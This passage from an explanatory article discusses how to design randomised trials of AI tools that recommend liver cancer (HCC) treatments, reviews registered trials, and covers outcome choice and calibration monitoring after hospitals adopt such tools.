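Alternatively, the board can record its plan before seeing the tool's recommendation. A coordinator outside the board then compares the plan with the recommendation. If they match, the patient gets that treatment and does not enter the trial. If they differ, a computer assigns the patient at random. With 60% mortality and disagreement in 20% of cases, the trial would screen about 2,060 patients and randomise about 410 of them.

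The computer could assign the treatment itself, so that half the patients get the board's choice and half get the tool's. Or it could assign only whether the board sees the tool's advice before making its final choice. Assigning the treatment gives the figure of 250 deaths, but physicians would have to give some patients a treatment they have just rejected.

Randomly assigning patients to the tumor board's recommendation or the tool's is ethical only if specialists are uncertain which is better. An independent panel would have to review each disagreement and exclude any patient for whom either treatment was unsafe, such as someone with encephalopathy for whom the tool recommended resection. Patients would need to know that the board and the tool disagreed, and some would reasonably prefer to follow the board. Because of the exclusions, the trial would measure the value of the tool's recommendations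 that the panel judged safe, but provide little evidence about how dangerous the others were.

A trial that shows the board the tool's advice for some patients and withholds it for others is easier to justify, because the board keeps the final decision for every patient. But the effect is smaller when the board rejects some of the advice. If the board accepts the tool's suggestion in only half of the cases where they disagree, the effect on the logarithmic scale halves and the trial needs about 990 deaths. This design is also closer to ordinary use, where physicians reject some advice, and its results include the harm from wrong advice that they accept.

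Withholding advice also causes a problem when the tool has detected something everyone missed. If its output shows tumour in the invented patient's portal vein and the board has planned TACE, somebody has to check the scan before treatment, whichever group he is in. The protocol therefore needs an independent physician who can pass on urgent findings without revealing the recommendation. The trial would then somewhat understate the tool's benefit, because patients in the control group would receive some of it.

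Board members also learn from the tool's reasoning and may apply it to patients in the control group. Randomising whole hospitals instead of individual patients avoids this but requires more patients. If each hospital enrols 100 patients and outcomes within a hospital are only slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.02), the required number roughly triples. The software also has to stay unchanged throughout the trial, which may be hard if recruitment takes three years and the tool uses a commercial language model.

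A trial confined to disagreements also misses what happens when the tool confirms a wrong plan. A compromise is to randomise all 2,060 patients to a board that sees the tool's advice or one that doesn't. The tool would run silently for the control group, and the main analysis would cover only the disagreements. The other 1,650 or so patients would show whether confirmation is harmful, although with about 990 deaths the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 16% or more in the hazard of death.

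CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should name the exact version of the software, explain how they chose the input data and dealt with poor or missing inputs, describe how the output contributed to the decision, and analyse the software's errors. Under SPIRIT-AI, they should give similar details in the protocol, before the trial begins.

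### What the trial registries contain

Lei and colleagues counted 226 original studies, published up to January 2025, on AI and imaging in the interventional treatment of HCC. As of October 2026, however, no completed randomised trial appears to have tested AI-guided treatment choice in HCC. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, concludes that there is still limited evidence that AI improves decisions or outcomes in liver medicine.

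One registered trial is designed to make the right comparison. According to Syfrah, the Second Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University intends to randomise 1,000 patients after surgeons have completely removed their HCC (NCT07417800). Clinicians will choose the follow-on treatment using a model's prediction in one group, and guidelines and experience in the other. The listed options are TACE alone or TACE with lenvatinib, and the main outcome is survival without recurrence for up to three years. The trial had not begun recruiting when the record was last updated in February 2026, and the main results are due in 2029.

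The model analyses microscope slides of the removed tumour, so it could not help the invented patient's board choose a first treatment. The trial may also be too small. If 45% of patients relapse or die within three years, the trial will record about 450 events, enough to detect an overall hazard ratio of 0.77. If the model changed treatment for half the patients, the change would have to cut their hazard of relapse or death by about 41% to produce that overall ratio.

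The eligibility rules require complete follow-up data, which don't yet exist when a patient joins the study. If the researchers apply this rule by removing patients who later drop out, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Several other studies have AI in their titles but mainly test drugs. Three in China use a deep learning model to select patients, but each tests HAIC, the infused chemotherapy, combined with lenvatinib and an immunotherapy drug (Syfrah; ClinicalTrialsFinder, *Neoadjuvant Therapy in Patients With Resectable HCC*; DecenTrialz, *Precision Treatment of Unresectable HCC Guided by Multi-omics Deep Learning Models*, 2024).

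| Registration | Patients | Comparison | Status in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCT07282184 | 144, early-stage | Combination before surgery or surgery alone; not randomised | Recruiting; main results due June 2027 |
| NCT06420440 | 160, resectable | Combination before surgery or immediate surgery; randomised | Recruiting |
| NCT06463444 | 30, unresectable | None | Recruiting |

If the drug combination works, these studies could succeed even with a model that picked patients at random. To test the model, researchers would also have to enrol patients it did not select, randomise them to the same treatments, and check whether the drugs helped them less.

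Trials of tumour detection don't test whether AI improves treatment choice. The University of Hong Kong has registered a randomised trial comparing an AI algorithm with LI-RADS for diagnosing HCC on CT, with 250 patients. FindATrial lists it twice under different registration numbers, as *Comparing an AI algorithm to standard imaging for liver cancer diagnosis* and *Using AI to improve liver cancer diagnosis on CT scans*. A positive result would support using the algorithm to find tumours. FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Treatment Choices for Early Liver Cancer* describes an observational study that will build two prognostic models from the scans of 200 patients, not test whether using them improves treatment choices. Software that plans where a surgeon should cut would also need its own trials, since it is used after the board has chosen resection.

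### Choosing outcomes that matter

Overall survival is the hardest outcome to misinterpret because it counts deaths from cancer, liver failure and treatment. Recurrence-free survival needs less follow-up, but it can improve even when patients are harmed in other ways. If a tool prevented 40 recurrences per 1,000 patients but caused 15 extra cases of liver failure, it could look successful in a trial that counted only recurrence or death. Researchers should report liver failure separately, using a definition fixed in advance, such as new ascites, encephalopathy or variceal bleeding.

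A trial's exclusions can leave out the harm it should measure. NCT07282184, the study of 144 early-stage patients, excludes anyone who dies within 90 days of surgery. Those deaths would include patients whose livers could not tolerate the operation after drug treatment.

Researchers can measure quality of life with the EORTC QLQ-C30 questionnaire and its HCC module, given at fixed dates. The sickest patients are the least likely to complete the forms, so an average of completed forms will overestimate quality of life, especially in the sicker group. Days spent alive and out of hospital are a cruder measure but are available for nearly everyone.

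Studies should count harm from wrong advice separately. Nobody can know how a patient would have done on the other treatment, so advice should count as wrong only if it contains an error reviewers can check, such as relying on a false fact or ignoring a contraindication. Reviewers who do not know the patient's outcome could examine every case in which the board changed its plan after seeing the tool's advice. They would record whether the new plan was safer and grade how serious any possible injury was. A tool that improved 30 plans and made 10 dangerous would be hard to defend, even if average survival rose slightly.

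### Monitoring after adoption

A hospital that adopts a tool after a good trial still has to watch for changes in its patients, scanners and treatments. The three-monthly outcome review can include a calibration check. Suppose 60 patients have TACE each quarter and the invented liver failure model predicts an average risk of 15%, or nine cases. If the hospital investigates whenever there are 15 or more cases, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of quarters. If the real risk has risen to 26%, the hospital will detect the change in a given quarter about 62% of the time, and within two quarters about 85% of the time. Few hospitals perform that many procedures, so smaller ones would need to pool their results.

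A successful tool can also look miscalibrated. When the model predicts a high risk of liver failure after TACE and the board chooses drugs instead, the predicted outcome never occurs. The patients who still receive TACE are those the board judged safe for other reasons, and they will tend to do better than predicted. Recalibrating the model to their results would make it underestimate the risk for the next high-risk patient. The reviewer should therefore analyse patients according to the treatment they received and whether the model's advice changed it.

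Hospitals should revalidate a tool after changes such as a new scanner, a new first-choice drug, a revised guideline or a software update, without waiting for bad outcomes. A supplier may replace the language model behind a tool without changing anything the physician sees, so the hospital's contract should require notice and a chance to rerun a fixed set of past cases. If the new version recommends a different treatment in five of 100 cases, a specialist can review those five before the tumor board sees another recommendation.
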